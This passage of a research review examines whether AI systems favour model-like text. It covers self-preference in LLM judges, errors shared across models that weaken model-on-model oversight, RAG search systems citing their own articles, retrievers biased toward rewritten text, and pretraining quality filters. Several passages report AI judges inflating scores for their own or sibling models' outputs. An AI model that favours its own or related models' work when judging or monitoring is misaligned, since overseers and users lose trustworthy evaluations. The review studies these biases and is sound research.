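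The team could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so it used open models to test whether perplexity explained self-preference. Most of these models rated answers with lower perplexity more highly, and several did so more strongly than people did. Among answers of similar perplexity, most models did not favour their own over other models'. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so apparent self-preference could just be a preference for familiar text.

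Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern without letting any judge see its own writing. In their 9,312 comparisons, each judge supported answers from its own model family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. The gap did not shrink when the team adjusted for people's blind verdicts on which answer was better. Text from a judge's own family was much more predictable to it, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other families. When the team also adjusted for this difference, the family effect fell by 61%, though that doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference.

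Perplexity also only weakly predicts a judge's individual choices. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared a judge's preferences between English and Chinese answers with the answers' perplexities, and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge favoured English even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

Other features of style may matter too. According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in the same style. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote it. A model that writes long answers could therefore do well with every judge, whether or not its text is familiar.

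Recognition is harder to test, because a text that a model can recognise is usually also familiar to it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. Ten models each picked 20 sentences for a story from a list of 200 describing events, characters, settings and styles, and did this 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one.

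Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models' selections scored well with nearly every judge, and some judges gave high scores in general. The team adjusted for both. They also excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, although an analysis that let the bias vary between judges found no significant effect.

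Labels changed the scores much more. The team told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and the true author made no significant difference. In a second test, on full research proposals, the same labels raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

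Chae and colleagues argue that their blind test is evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference, because each model had a characteristic pattern of choosing story elements and still didn't favour its own selections. This argument is weak because all the models chose from the same ready-made sentences, which removed the familiar wording that Wataoka and colleagues' explanation depends on. The blind test does show that a recognisable pattern of choices isn't enough to produce self-preference.

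Real model names had a different effect from the phrase "your own selection". When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the name of the model that wrote each answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Perhaps a judge does not reliably recognize a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own.

Web pages carry neither kind of label, so a judge would have to recognise its own text from the wording. Żatuchin cites studies by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues that found no consistent ability to do this across ten models. Recognition therefore seems unlikely to bias ratings of web text much. It could matter more when software tells a model that a draft is its own, as some systems do when a model revises its work.

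### Other models' text

If familiarity is an important cause, judges should also favour text by other models, particularly those in the same family. The medical study included two models from each of four families. On average, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average covers both a model's own answers and its sibling's, but the two parts can be estimated using the earlier figure of 1.22.

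Let $s$ be the advantage that a model gives its own answers and $b$ the advantage that it gives its sibling's, both compared with judges from other families. The sibling is one of the seven "other judges" in the earlier measure, so

$$\frac{s+b}{2} = 1.27, \qquad s - \frac{b}{7} = 1.22$$

which gives $s \approx 1.4$ and $b \approx 1.2$. On this rough estimate, the models favoured their siblings' answers almost as much as their own. Ansari and colleagues caution that separating the two properly would take more models per family.

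*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models it studied favoured their own image captions, and that some related models favoured each other's. Its standardised scores show which captions each model favoured compared with the other judges, but not how many points the bias added. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards models from their own family.

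Most of these studies compare one model's text with another's, but a preference for model-written text over human text could also drive a trust loop. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested for this preference in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), using 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one human-written description and one from each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders.

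Żatuchin re-analysed the data. GPT-4's product descriptions beat the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on which model was choosing. Human judges picked them only 36% of the time. Across all writers and choosers, model-written text won about 78% of comparisons for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films. The human and model descriptions drew on the same facts, so greater accuracy probably doesn't explain the large gap on products.

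The preference was not for a model's own text in particular. After accounting for each writer's general appeal and each chooser's habits, Żatuchin estimated that models chose their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. That difference was too small to distinguish from zero, although the test had a 97% chance of detecting a difference of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. The underlying data are public.

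All five models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the preference in current models is uncertain. The medical study included newer models, but they judged only model-written answers, so its results don't resolve this uncertainty.

People don't always prefer human writing either, which makes the earlier evidence of bias against it from Yang and colleagues harder to interpret. In their experiment, GPT-4 gave its own answers an average of 4.56 out of 5 and human answers 2.77, but 50 human raters also preferred GPT-4's answers, by 4.79 to 3.58, a gap of 1.21 points. Only three of the six models showed a larger gap than people did. The gap was about 1.8 points for GPT-4, ChatGPT and Solar (a version of Llama 2), and between 0.5 and 0.8 points for the other three.

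Yang and colleagues also had ChatGPT and Claude 2 choose the best of three answers, one from each model and one from a person. Each model chose the other model's answer more often than its own. ChatGPT chose the human answer 4% of the time and Claude 2 never did, while human judges chose it 9% of the time. These results fit a shared preference for model-written answers better than self-preference, but the human judges largely shared that preference.

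### Errors that models share

A judge can also overrate a false text, such as the contractor's page about the sealant, because it has learned the same falsehood. Here the claim causes the high rating, rather than the style. But when many models make the same error, model-like text tends to contain it, so a judge that shares the error still rates such text more highly than its accuracy warrants.

In experiments, it is hard to separate a model's preference for its own style from its agreement with what the text says. Żatuchin discusses a test by Tan and colleagues in which models answered questions using two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. The models relied on passages they had written themselves about 15 percentage points more than the other results would predict. But a passage that a model writes from memory repeats information the model already has, so the test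 doesn't show whether the model favoured its own writing or just agreed with the content.

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Even Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Those questions made up about 22% of the test.

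*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had picked among these at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. Instead, its share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, which implies an average of about 60%. Some of these "errors" may be correct answers that the answer key wrongly rejects. Others may come from options that also tempt people.

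A second model is less useful as a check when it makes the same errors as the first. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), measured how similar judges were to other models on thousands of exam questions. According to Awuni and colleagues' summary, judges favoured models that behaved like them, so the problem isn't limited to a model judging itself. A more accurate judge helps only partly. It makes fewer mistakes, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models also agree more often when both are wrong. Another strong model is therefore more likely to share the mistakes that a strong judge still makes.

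## Search systems that retrieve and cite their own writing

A bias towards model-like text could also affect AI search systems, which choose web pages to read and cite for each question. These systems would trust model-like text in the sense that they select it more often, and this trust could reinforce itself without retraining. If someone publishes a model's answer as a web page, a later search could find the page, and the model would then base its next answer partly on its earlier one.

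Most AI search uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). When a homeowner asks how long a roof sealant lasts, a search program finds the pages in its index that best match the question. The software then pastes text from those pages into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer and cites the pages it relied on. A preference for text that resembles a model's writing could arise when the search program ranks the pages or when the model decides which of them to use.

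### The *RAG Collapse* simulations

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this cycle with 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the same questions in January 2026. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from the available pages, then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles for the next round. The simulation had three versions:

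- In *Replace All*, new articles replaced every page after each round.
- In *Replace One*, a new article replaced one original page per round, so no originals remained by round 10.
- In *Search*, the original pages stayed in a pool. New articles joined them one at a time, and a search program picked the ten most relevant passages in each round.

Most of the questions asked for a comparison, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?" Druck and Smith counted these as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. The rest were open-ended, such as "How can I improve my personal branding?", and counted as collapsed when GPT-5.2 classified all ten sampled pairs of answers as paraphrases.

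| Simulation | Model | Comparison questions collapsed at the end | Open-ended questions collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 88% | 95% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 98% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 77% | 75% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 83% |

Of the 1,528 runs, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. The published percentages imply that about 126 runs (8%) already met the definition of collapse before Druck and Smith added the first new article. When they added no articles, the answers varied only as much as expected from repeated sampling.

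One of the questions was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" GPT-5.2 began with six pages, including a Wikipedia list and a TechRadar article, and gave ten different answers. All ten named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie. Druck and Smith then ran Replace One. By round five, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. xQc was in all ten, while Ninja, a frequent choice at first, was in none. The list stayed the same for the rest of the run. But across nine runs of the same question, the final list named different streamers each time, so it depended partly on chance.

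By the end of Replace All and Replace One, the only pages available were the model's own, so the high collapse rates don't show that it favours its own writing. The early rounds are more informative. In Replace One, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed after a single new article was added, when it made up 10% to 20% of the pages. In Replace All, where the model had by then written every page, the figure was 28.7%.

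### The model's own answer, or AI prose in general?

To find out why one article had so much influence, Druck and Smith examined the round in which it competed with the original pages. They used the detector GPTZero to sort the originals into AI-written and human-written pages. GPT-5.2 Chat cited its own article at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for the AI-written originals and 7.4% for the human-written ones.

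GPT-5.2 also rated the new articles higher than the originals on some measures of quality. On a five-point scale, they scored 1.23 points higher for answering the question directly and 0.78 points higher for relevance, but no higher for accuracy. Among the 193 pages with full marks for directness, relevance and organisation, the citation rate was still 38.2% for self-authored articles and 13.3% for originals. After adjusting for all eight of GPT-5.2's quality scores, Druck and Smith estimated that self-authorship added 26 percentage points to a page's citation rate, while AI authorship of an original page added nothing.

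This is evidence against a general trust in AI prose, which should have helped the AI-written originals too. It better fits a preference for the model's own answer. But the originals were all pages that ChatGPT had already cited. If ChatGPT favoured AI-written pages then, a human-written page would have needed other strengths to be cited, and those strengths could hide the preference in the later comparison. The quality scores would only partly correct for this.

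It is also unclear what "self-authorship" measures. Each new article came from the same model, gave that model's answer, addressed the exact question and drew on the other pages in the prompt. Because it combines those pages, the article can support nearly every sentence of a new answer, while each original page supports only some. A model with no bias toward its own writing might therefore cite the article for convenience. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they cannot separate content from style, and suggest adding an article that gives a different answer or one by another model. If GPT-5.2 cited Claude's article on the same pages as often as its own, self-authorship would not be the cause.

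Other studies give some reason to suspect that content contributes to models' preference for their own writing. Żatuchin found that models had no clear preference for their own descriptions when all the descriptions drew on the same facts. In the data from Tan and colleagues, models did rely more on their own passages, which had an advantage of about 20 percentage points, compared with 16 for passages by a related model. These estimates are rough because they come from only four models. Related models probably share beliefs as well as style, so shared content may help explain why both kinds of passage had an advantage.

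Druck and Smith left out factual questions because the answers to those should agree, so their results show a loss of variety, not the spread of errors. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) did study factual questions in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*. Four models answered 2,391 of them using Wikipedia pages, either unchanged or in one of 13 altered forms, including paraphrases and summaries by Llama and Gemma. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the correct answer survived the rewriting, and model-written versions had no special advantage. But the team never put model-written versions and originals in the same prompt. Ross and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which self-preference disappeared on factual questions and the answer depended on the accuracy of the text.

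The simulations also added no new human-written pages. In the earlier example of a document pool, a steady supply of fresh text stopped a moderate bias from taking over. Druck and Smith say that including such text would have introduced too many free parameters. They also say they have not proved that collapse is already happening. Because the models never changed, the simulations could show the effect of a fixed bias but not whether that bias grows.

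Druck and Smith both work for Graphite, which has a commercial interest in this subject because companies that fear disappearing from AI answers are potential customers. The biographies accompanying *AI Search Collapse*, Graphite's own version of the study, describe the company as a growth agency with clients such as Adobe and Upwork. Smith, its chief executive, teaches search engine optimisation. The raw data from the experiments are public.

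### Do AI-written pages crowd out others?

In the same study, GPTZero classified 38.9% of ChatGPT's references as AI-written in January 2026 (the match with the citation rate above is a coincidence) and 42.7% in June. The June share was 45.8% for comparison questions and 27.5% for open-ended ones. These figures are far above the 16% that Allaham and Diakopoulos found across four AI search engines. The gap may be partly because most of Druck and Smith's questions were of the "best product" kind that marketers write pages for, and because they counted pages that GPTZero labelled as mixed as AI-written. The figures don't show how many of the pages ChatGPT itself wrote.

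In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the search company NAVER tested what happens as such pages accumulate. They took 1,000 search questions with known answers and collected ten Google results for each. They then used GPT-5-nano, a small and inexpensive model, to combine material from those results into 20 new articles per question, instructing it to write like a search optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords from the originals. They added the articles one at a time and recorded how many reached the top ten results. One ranker was BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula that gives rare words more weight, and the other was GPT-5-nano itself.

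| AI-written share of the pool | AI-written share of the top ten: BM25 | AI-written share of the top ten: model ranker | Answer accuracy: BM25 | Answer accuracy: model ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

AI-written pages made up a larger share of the search results than of the pool being searched, while the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed. Anyone who monitored only accuracy would have missed the change in sources.

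The figures are weak evidence that a model favours model-like text for reasons other than accuracy. A judge model found the correct answer in 66.8% of the AI-written articles and 51.7% of the Google results. Each question had 20 AI-written articles and ten Google results, so about 72% of the correct pages were AI-written. A ranker that chose correct pages at random would therefore have raised the AI-written share from 67% to 72%. The distinctive keywords could explain much of the remaining increase, especially since BM25, which contains no language model, reached 81%. The clearest sign of an extra preference in the model ranker is its eight-point lead over BM25 when half the pool was AI-written, but that lead had disappeared by the end.

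Yu and colleagues also tested deliberately misleading pages. GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait articles without seeing the Google results, then replaced facts in them with plausible errors. With BM25 ranking, these pages made up 14% to 24% of the top ten in the reported rounds, although the answering model cited almost none of them. When GPT-5-nano ranked the results, they made up less than 0.1%. GPT-5-nano had also written the pages, so a strong preference for its own prose should have raised that share.

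The ranker was probably responding to something other than falsehood, such as the misleading pages' clickbait style or poor match with the question. The judge found that 38% of these pages still contained the correct answer, yet the ranker rejected nearly all of those too. A well-organised article without the clickbait style but with one wrong number, like the contractor's page about the sealant, might rank much higher.

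### Why search programs favour rewritten text

Many search programs use a *neural retriever*, a model that converts the question and each passage into a list of numbers and ranks passages by how well their numbers match the question's. It is usually much smaller than the model that writes the answer. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, tested how these retrievers treat model-written text. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. Human raters compared 50 originals from each collection with their rewrites and found no difference in quality for 86% of the abstracts and 90% of the Wikipedia passages.

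Dai and colleagues scored each retriever on how highly it ranked the relevant originals ($H$) and the relevant rewrites ($M$), and expressed the gap relative to the average of the two:

$$\text{relative difference} = \frac{H-M}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H+M)}\times 100\%$$

A negative result means the retriever favours model-written text. On the scientific abstracts, the retriever ANCE put a relevant rewrite first for 24.7% of questions and a relevant original first for 15.3%, a relative difference of −47%. All four neural retrievers favoured the rewrites. BM25, a keyword search method, favoured the originals by 24% on the same test, perhaps because people had written the questions. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword search favours model-written documents when a model has rephrased the question. This could matter for AI search systems that write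 their own queries.

One proposed explanation is perplexity, which is also a possible cause of bias in judge models. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite passages with different amounts of randomness. Less random rewrites had lower perplexity, and ANCE scored them as more relevant, although human raters saw little difference in quality. The researchers then estimated the effect of perplexity for six retrievers on three collections. Lower perplexity raised the scores in 16 of the 18 cases, but only ten of those effects were statistically significant. The estimates are valid only if AI authorship affects a retriever's score solely through perplexity. If model-written text is also more focused or more specific, the estimated effect of perplexity wrongly includes the effects of those differences.

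Later work puts more emphasis on how developers train the retrievers. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. Five were trained mainly on examples that people had labelled as relevant to a question. These five favoured model-written text on every collection, though nine of the 70 differences could be due to chance. Results for the other eight were mixed.

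Huang and colleagues argue that retrievers learn to favour model rewrites because the rewrites resemble the passages that people marked as relevant in the training data. Both tend to have lower perplexity and more specific vocabulary than the rest of a collection. To test this, the team trained retrievers using irrelevant examples drawn from passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions, which removed most of the difference in style between relevant and irrelevant examples. The average bias was −0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.109 when the irrelevant examples came from the wider collection. The less biased retrievers were also somewhat worse at search.

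Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) found in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* that retrievers trained on labelled examples favoured comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, whatever the question. These retrievers were worse at finding niche or highly technical documents, even relevant ones. A preference like this could help explain why the search program in Druck and Smith's simulation retrieved the new articles more often than chance would predict. It would also put the manufacturer's data sheet at a disadvantage against the contractor's article before any language model had processed either.

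### Training a retriever on model-written text

If training creates the bias, the amount of model-written text in the training data could affect its strength. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested this with the two collections from Dai and colleagues. They compared several versions of each retriever, including one trained on the original passages and one trained on Llama 2's rewrites of them. The table gives the relative difference for the retriever Contriever. Negative numbers again mean a preference for model-written text.

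| Contriever's training | Scientific abstracts | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|
| No labelled examples | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| MS MARCO, a widely used set of labelled web passages | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| Human-written passages from the same collection | −16.5% | +96.4% |
| Llama 2 rewrites of those passages | −57.1% | −49.7% |

Xion and Nejdl ran the last two kinds of training on four retrievers and both collections. In all eight comparisons, the version trained on rewrites was more favourable to model-written text than the version trained on the originals, though in one it still preferred human text overall. Perplexity did not explain the preferences. When Xion and Nejdl measured it with each retriever's own internal network, the retriever gave the passage with lower perplexity the higher relevance score only about half the time.

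This is direct evidence for premise 4, that training on model-like text increases the preference for it, at least in small retrievers. The design may account for some of the effect's size, since every correct passage in the training data was a rewrite, and real training data would be mixed. Xion and Nejdl also chose the training passages themselves, whereas in a trust loop the retriever's rankings would determine what the next version learned from.

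## Quality filters that choose web text for training

Developers who build a pretraining collection from the web often use a small model to score every page for quality, then keep the pages that score well. Premise 3, that one model's ratings decide what the next model learns, is therefore true here almost by design. It remains unclear whether these filters score model-like text higher than its accuracy justifies.

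### How a filter works

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe building such a filter for a family of French and English models. They first used Llama 3.1 70B to label 500,000 web pages as low, medium or high quality, based on criteria including accuracy, clarity, grammar and usefulness. Running a model that large on billions of pages would take too much computing power, so they trained a much smaller classifier to predict Llama's labels. On 10,000 pages, its labels matched Llama's 81% of the time.

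The classifier then scored 6.5 billion English pages in about 2,800 hours of GPU time, reading at most 512 tokens of each. The team kept the top 10% of pages, which held 651 billion of the original 4.7 trillion tokens. Llama's ratings of 500,000 pages in effect determined which of the billions of other pages the team kept.

### How a model's taste gets in

FineWeb-Edu is one of two open collections that set the pattern for this kind of filtering in 2024. It is the educational part of FineWeb, which Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. Its classifier learned from scores of 0 to 5 that Llama 3 70B gave pages for educational quality (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026). The collection includes only pages that scored at least 3 (The Decoder, *Research shows that high-quality education data is key to AI performance*). If Llama 3 overrates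 model-like prose, as some judge models do, the classifier can learn the same bias.

In the other collection, DCLM, models can influence the choice of pages more directly. Its classifier is a fastText model, a simple program that scores a text by its words and short phrases. According to *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the classifier's examples of good text were model-written instructions and answers from OpenHermes 2.5, a 2023 collection, and popular posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier learned to tell these from general web text, so any wording typical of chatbots could raise a page's score. The Reddit posts may limit this effect, because features that both sources share would be the most useful to the classifier.

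Later collections mostly follow FineWeb-Edu in using a language model to label text. *Meta-rater* (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to rate 500,000 examples, and *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to label 20,000 documents line by line. The labelling prompt for *CuraWeb* (2026) includes a separate score for writing, which gives full marks to text without spelling, grammar or punctuation errors. Models rarely make such errors, so this score would favour their text even if the labelling model had no bias.

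People don't always agree with the labels. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), master's students scored 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose classifier scores changed most when a model rewrote them.

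Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also list Llama 3 among the models whose developers used classifier-based filtering. So a filter helped choose the training data for Llama 3, which later labelled the examples for another filter. This would be a trust loop only if each new labelling model favoured model-like text more than the last, and none of these studies tested that.

### Do filters keep more model-written text?

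In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same filters to human and model-written text. The human text was YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots could have written them. The team had 35 models write comments on the same videos, then combined short comments into longer documents. The filters removed near-duplicates, documents with unusual tokens and the least readable 1% of documents. They also removed documents whose perplexity, measured with the small model GPT-2, was more than two standard deviations from the average.

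The filters kept the highest proportions of the human comments and the most varied model-written set. To produce that set, the team had several models each write about a different theme from the real comments. The filters removed more documents from the less varied model-written sets. They therefore gave model text no general advantage, which makes sense because two of them penalise repetition and very predictable wording.

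The experiment is a weaker test of quality classifiers because the team used them only to describe the documents, not to remove any. Educational scores were similar for human and model-written comments. A general quality classifier put most of the less varied model-written documents in its middle grade and spread the human ones more widely. Removing only the lowest grade might therefore favour the model text, while keeping only the highest might favour the human text. The documents also differed in length, as the team aimed for about 200 words when combining human comments but only 40 for the varied model-written set.

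Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested classifiers more directly. They instructed Qwen 2.5 72B to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that passed only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
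| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6–7% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

When a model rewrote web pages in Wikipedia style, their average scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose in all 26 subject areas examined. This is good evidence that a model can get a page through a filter by rewriting it, even without being told to add information. But the study doesn't separate the effect of the style from that of model authorship, and scores might have risen just as much if a person had rewritten the pages in the same style. Testing for a bias towards model text would require comparing model and human rewrites in that style.

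### The choice of good examples

Godey and colleagues showed how much a filter's training examples can matter. They took 35 questions with solutions from tests that researchers use to compare models: 15 from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school maths problems) and ten from GPQA (advanced science questions). They hid these among 99,965 FineWeb pages and ranked all the pages with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier ranked all the MMLU and GSM8K items in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank such items highly. The team's own classifier, whose labels covered general quality, did not noticeably favour them.

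If a filter keeps a fraction $q$ of all pages and a fraction $r$ of one kind of page, that kind's share of the collection changes by a factor of

$$\frac{r}{q}$$

Keeping only the top 5% of pages with DCLM's classifier would raise the share of MMLU and GSM8K items from 0.025% of pages to 0.5%.

This test examined the format of the text, not who wrote it. But a short question followed by a direct answer and brief reasoning is also common in chatbot text, and DCLM's good examples contained a lot of it. A developer could calculate the same factor for model-written pages by running a labelled mix of human and model text through the filter.

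The hidden items were few, but a real collection provides some evidence of the same effect. Godey and colleagues found the exact text of 24% of MMLU questions in the training data for OLMo 2, an open model trained partly on DCLM, compared with 1% in the data for its predecessor, whose developers used a different filter. Other changes to the data could explain some of the increase, and some matches were questions too generic to indicate a leak.

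Text selected by their own filter produced models that did worse on standard tests than most leading models of similar size but wrote better continuations of ordinary text. A judge model rated the continuations, so that result could reflect the kind of bias that a filter's labels might contain.

### Web pages that models rewrite

Developers also use models to rewrite web pages before training on them. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to work out the purpose of each page and write an improved version. They kept the 10% of rewrites that scored highest on a classifier trained with the same examples of good text as DCLM's. About 82% of the selected rewrites came from pages that DCLM's filter would have rejected.

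They trained models of three sizes and tested each on 22 tasks. The scores below are adjusted so that guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtered web text | Rewritten text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.9 | 27.0 | 29.9 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 31.7 | 37.5 |
| 7 billion | 42.0 | not tested | 44.5 |

Rewritten text helped only when mixed with original text. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with a mixture containing 60% original text, while an equal mixture scored 36.4. For the largest model, adding rewritten text worked better than doubling the supply of web pages to filter, which gave a score of 42.5.

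These gains give developers a reason to put far more model-written text into pretraining than a filter's bias alone would add. In an equal mixture, half the training text is model-written even if the filter has no preference for it. The rewriting model can also add claims of its own. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama was likely to supply more of the content itself when a page contained little information. If the contractor's page about leaks didn't say how long the sealant lasts, the rewritten version might include a figure from Llama's training.

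The team left fact-checking the rewrites to future work, but found that adding them improved the trained models' results on tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness. This is evidence against widespread damage, though such tests could easily miss mistakes about obscure products.

Niklaus and colleagues compared many ways of rewriting web pages by training models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, and scoring them on 12 tests. In their best method, a small model, SmolLM2, turned each page into a table followed by a question and answer. Training on a mix of these rewrites and original text gave a score of 17.18, compared with 13.77 for DCLM alone, though DCLM did better on two tests of everyday reasoning. They warn that some of the gain may come from the rewrites' similarity to the test format, a problem that also affects DCLM's filter.

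Niklaus and colleagues also found that tidier text does not always train better models. When asked to write maths problems with solutions, Qwen 3 included both every time, while SmolLM2 gave complete solutions in only 68% of its outputs. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still performed better. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text, as many of Qwen 3's outputs started with the same words.

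For code, rewriting seems to help more than filtering. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reports that filtering by a model's scores improved results on two coding tests by less than one point. Rewriting the code gave much larger gains but used 22% more compute.

### Separating clarity from accuracy

Filters may be right to favour clear, explanatory prose, because a model can learn more from a good explanation than from menu items and fragments. Niklaus and colleagues found that FineWeb pages with educational scores of 4 or 5 produced a much better model than pages with scores of 0 or 1 (11.82 compared with 8.83). Replacing half of the high-scoring text with Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the result to 13.14. The higher scores that filters give such rewrites may therefore be partly deserved.

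A quality filter can pass a page that is clearly written but wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026) studied a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to AI companies' web crawlers. Of its code samples, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of all the samples passed a public filtering pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. That pipeline relies mainly on rules about format, so the result doesn't show how a quality classifier would treat the same errors. A small classifier may not do much better, though, because it is unlikely to have learned specific facts such as how long a particular sealant lasts.

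One way to measure the difference would be to prepare four versions of each page, combining two styles with a true or false claim. For the sealant, both a polished article and a terse data sheet would say "ten years" in one version and "30 years" in another. If $S$ is the filter's score, then

$$\text{style effect} = \frac{(S_{\text{polished, true}} + S_{\text{polished, false}}) - (S_{\text{terse, true}} + S_{\text{terse, false}})}{2}$$

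$$\text{accuracy effect} = \frac{(S_{\text{polished, true}} + S_{\text{terse, true}}) - (S_{\text{polished, false}} + S_{\text{terse, false}})}{2}$$

If style had a large effect and accuracy had almost none, the filter would be selecting for presentation alone. Having both people and models write each version would also show whether authorship mattered.

Filter designers could use similar examples for training. In *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a filter for pages with images, using text that Claude 3 Sonnet had written at four levels of quality. Since Claude wrote both the good and the bad examples, the classifier could not succeed by favouring Claude's style. For web pages, the second-best level included factual errors, writing errors and poorly matched images, so the classifier could learn to mark such pages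 down without learning to judge accuracy.

A filter that favours clear writing but can't recognise errors may still make the training data more accurate, if clear web pages tend to be more accurate. Fact-checking random samples of the pages it keeps and discards, matched by topic, would show whether the kept pages are more accurate.

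## Does training teach a model which writing to believe?

A filter decides which pages a model trains on, but the model may still learn more from some of those pages than from others. Suppose the contractor's article about the sealant and the manufacturer's data sheet both pass the filter and appear equally often in the training data. If the model later gives the article's answer of "30 years" because the article resembled text that had been reliable before, the preference comes from how the model learns. Premise 3 would then hold for internalisation, even if no judge's score had affected which pages were chosen.

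### Random tags for reliable and unreliable sources

The closest test of this idea comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions of invented aliases for famous people and on questions about those aliases. Each definition consists of a tag, an alias and the person's name. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, qwerty is the tag and xyz is the alias for Cleopatra. The tags and aliases are random strings, so pretraining could not have taught the model which tag to trust.

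The first stage of training includes definitions and, as separate examples, questions and answers that use the aliases. The answers always fit the person a definition names if the definition has the reliable tag, and never do if it has the unreliable tag. The second stage includes new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions.

| Stage | Tag | Definition | Related question and answer in training |
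|---|---|---|---|
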